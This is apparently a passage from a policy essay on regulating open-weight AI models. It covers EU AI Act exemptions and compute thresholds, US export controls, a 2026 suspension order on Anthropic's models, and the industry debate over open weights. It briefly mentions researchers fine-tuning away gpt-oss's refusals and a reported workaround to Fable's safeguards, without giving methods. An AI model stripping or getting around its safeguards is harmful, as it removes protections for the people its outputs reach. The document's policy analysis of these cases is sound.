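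Some licences are harder to classify. Kimi K2's licence requires very large products to display the model's name. The Commission accepts attribution requirements but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users, and this clause has features of both. Google's licence for Gemma 3 forbids certain uses, which the safety exception might cover, but it also lets Google end a user's access. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's requirement that providers guarantee not to restrict use through their intellectual property rights. Most downloadable models avoid these problems. Of 68 open-weight models with a known licence in the QuelleIA catalogue, 47 had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, according to Clubic, although the catalogue's entry for Mistral Large 4 was wrong.

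### When a model has systemic risk

Even a model with a suitable licence loses the exemption if it has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that transparency and an open source licence are not enough to excuse the provider of such a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

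The formula for training operations (6 × parameters × tokens) gives a rough idea of which models exceed this threshold. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens, took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the same 42 billion active parameters as its predecessor, its 30 trillion tokens required

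6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

before reinforcement learning. This is also below the threshold, but Xiaomi would have to add the computing it used for reinforcement learning and for generating any training text it hasn't published. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A model of the same size trained on 40 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold and lose the exemption, even if Xiaomi published exactly the same components under the same licence. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would exceed it after about 16 trillion tokens, far fewer than Xiaomi used. A permissive licence would therefore probably not have earned K3 the exemption either.

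Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to open and closed models, but they suit closed ones better. For example, protecting the weights against theft serves no purpose once the developer has published them.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model recalled from the market. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI could obey a recall of GPT-6 Astra by switching off the service, but Xiaomi could not retrieve copies of MiMo that people had already downloaded.

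People who fine-tune an open model rarely take on a provider's duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For Olmo 3, that would mean training the whole model on about 2 trillion further tokens. Their duties would then cover only the modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. The rule protects small developers, but it doesn't account for the effect of a change. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss with further training, and an attacker could do the same to another model with far less than a third of its original computing.

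### Evaluation results without evaluation environments

The AI Act requires many providers to document how they tested a model and the results, but not to publish the tasks or give outsiders the scorer. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluation criteria and metrics. OpenAI could meet these requirements for GPT-6 Astra without releasing any of its internal tests.

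Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. Officials could then run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, but outside researchers have no such right.

Providers of closed models must document evaluation results for regulators, but the open source exemption removes this duty for open models. A provider that uses the exemption must still publish information on the model's capabilities and limitations. Regulators can download the weights and run their own tests, but they might not learn the results of the developer's tests.

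### US export controls on weights

In January 2025, the US government tried to control weights directly through the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights. The exemption reflected a practical limit, because an export licence cannot control who obtains a file that anyone can download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

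*To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion piece in Mint by investors at Andreessen Horowitz, cites two federal agencies that had already found no case for restricting open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration based its conclusion on marginal risk, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar conclusion about export controls. The investors blame earlier proposals to license or restrict open releases for discouraging American developers and leaving the market to Chinese ones. Their firm later signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights.

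### The 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that make it suitable for general use, while Mythos lacks some of them and was released to a smaller group.

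Anthropic had not published the weights, so the order affected people who used the model through an interface. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls could also apply to a company's internal tools and agents that send requests to the model on behalf of foreign staff.

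The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that reported it. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. This was a marginal-risk argument, which developers more often use to defend open weights. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and outsiders could not judge how serious the problem was.

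The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to about 100 American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Gold adds that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners at first.

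The order took effect quickly because it applied to an interface, not downloaded weights. The same episode gives customers a reason to prefer downloadable models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that such models end a dependence that lets one government switch off another country's capability overnight.

### The "trusted partners" discussion

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the controls were in force. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes their discussion of a scheme that would give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

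President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. The magazine compares the proposal to American policy on advanced chips, under which Washington decides who gets them and on what terms. Partners would be allowed to use an interface, and the United States could presumably withdraw that permission. The G7's openness typology doesn't name interfaces and had no bearing on this dispute.

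### The decision on government testing

In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, reports that the programme would not cover American open-weight models at first either. Officials would review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and would get access up to 30 days before release. They might review open-weight models later if those models' capabilities improved sharply.

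Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not intend to publish the framework. Companies could disagree with officials about what counted as "state-of-the-art". The programme gives the government access to models, but nothing in these reports suggests that the public would see the tests or that developers would have to hand over their own tests.

The exemption has a limited effect on the testing of published models. The government needs OpenAI's cooperation to test a model that OpenAI has not released, but it can download Chinese weights and test them without asking anyone. It can sometimes test a Chinese model before publication, as the US and British institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tests after publication come too late to change the release, so leaving out American open-weight models is hard to justify if any of them is as capable as the closed models under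 review. The usual reply is that open models are weaker. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by UK AISI that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible approach, saying that formal regulation would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours of approval. His objection applies to rules that name specific capabilities or tests, but a law could require testing and leave the choice of tests to an agency.

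### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress advanced a bill on 1 September 2026 that would promote American open models by encouraging the use of qualifying models in domestic and foreign trade. It would also require regular public announcements about risks from models developed by "foreign adversaries". Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, which names Representative Gabe Evans as the sponsor, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describe the bill in similar terms. Neither report describes a ban on Chinese weights, and advancing the bill did not make it law.

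Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the bill's sponsors of a double standard because it would treat models differently depending on where they came from. The bill does use both a model's openness and its developer's country as criteria. The developer's country may matter for some risks, such as political censorship in a model's answers, but it has little to do with others, such as the removal of safeguards, which anyone can do to an American open-weight model too. Hedlin acknowledges that users can often remove safeguards easily, and wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models as a national priority.

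### The July letter

In July 2026, reports circulated that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

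The signatories argue that open weights let smaller organisations build on advanced models, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject a ban, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and because outsiders can miss failures in closed models. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

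Many signatories would benefit from these policies. The Hindustan Times points out that NVIDIA can sell chips to more customers if many small developers need them, and that Meta's open models undercut rivals without harming its advertising business. Hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together AI, which also signed, earn money by running other developers' weights. OpenAI signed although most of its business depends on closed models. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence for the letter's arguments, though the signatories' interests don't refute them.

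### Anthropic's reply

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as isolated after Google and OpenAI, its largest closed-model rivals, joined the letter. The Next Web reports that some supporters attributed Anthropic's refusal to its business model. It also describes Project Glasswing, the company's preferred alternative, which gives approved organisations early access to Anthropic's cyber models, but not to the weights, so that they can find and fix security flaws.

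In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would be ineffective, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes this position as a narrow line between opposing bans and supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems.

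Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls are meant to stop authoritarian governments from training powerful models at all, and would not apply to any component of a released model. He notes that the most dangerous model might be one that its developer never releases. The measures against distillation concern the interface. Only the testing requirement would directly affect the release of weights.

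The Hindustan Times objects that all three measures favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. Mandatory tests could burden a small developer more than Anthropic, although Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

### Where the two sides disagree

The letter's signatories and Amodei nearly agree on distillation. The signatories defend it as a normal technique but want targeted laws and contracts against unlawful extraction from closed models, and Amodei endorses that approach in his reply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a similar position in a post quoted by TechRadar, supporting open source AI but not the copying of American companies' work. This dispute concerns how Moonshot may have used Claude's interface. Moonshot denies the accusation, according to TechRadar. The dispute would be the same if Moonshot had kept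 Kimi K3's weights secret, and banning those weights would not stop another company from collecting Claude's outputs.

The two sides do disagree about the weights of very capable models. The signatories expect that more people will find flaws and develop safeguards if they can examine the weights, and that broad access will help defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. His argument is weaker for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. We therefore can't infer much about the risks of open weights in biology from their benefits in cybersecurity.

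They also disagree about when the government should act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is riskier with weights than with an interface, because the developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. This supports testing the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights. But Amodei does not settle what should happen when an open-weight model fails the tests. If its developer cannot make it safe, the government would have to forbid the release or allow it despite the result. Enforcing the tests could therefore mean banning individual releases, though not open weights as a category.

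Others favour stricter limits. Just Security summarises their fears that users will fine-tune open models for harmful purposes and that safeguards will disappear once the weights are public. The gpt-oss experiments support the concern about safeguards but don't establish the marginal risk of any other release. Limiting only American releases would leave Chinese weights available, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

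Opponents of restrictions make a similar point about competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries. In November, the Cato Institute warned against policies that favour one type of model, but accepted that using Chinese models in certain infrastructure might raise valid concerns.

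The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, proposes giving leading American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The schedule would give users more certainty than one-off releases do. The proposal assumes that some models are good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, a range the institute admits may be narrow.
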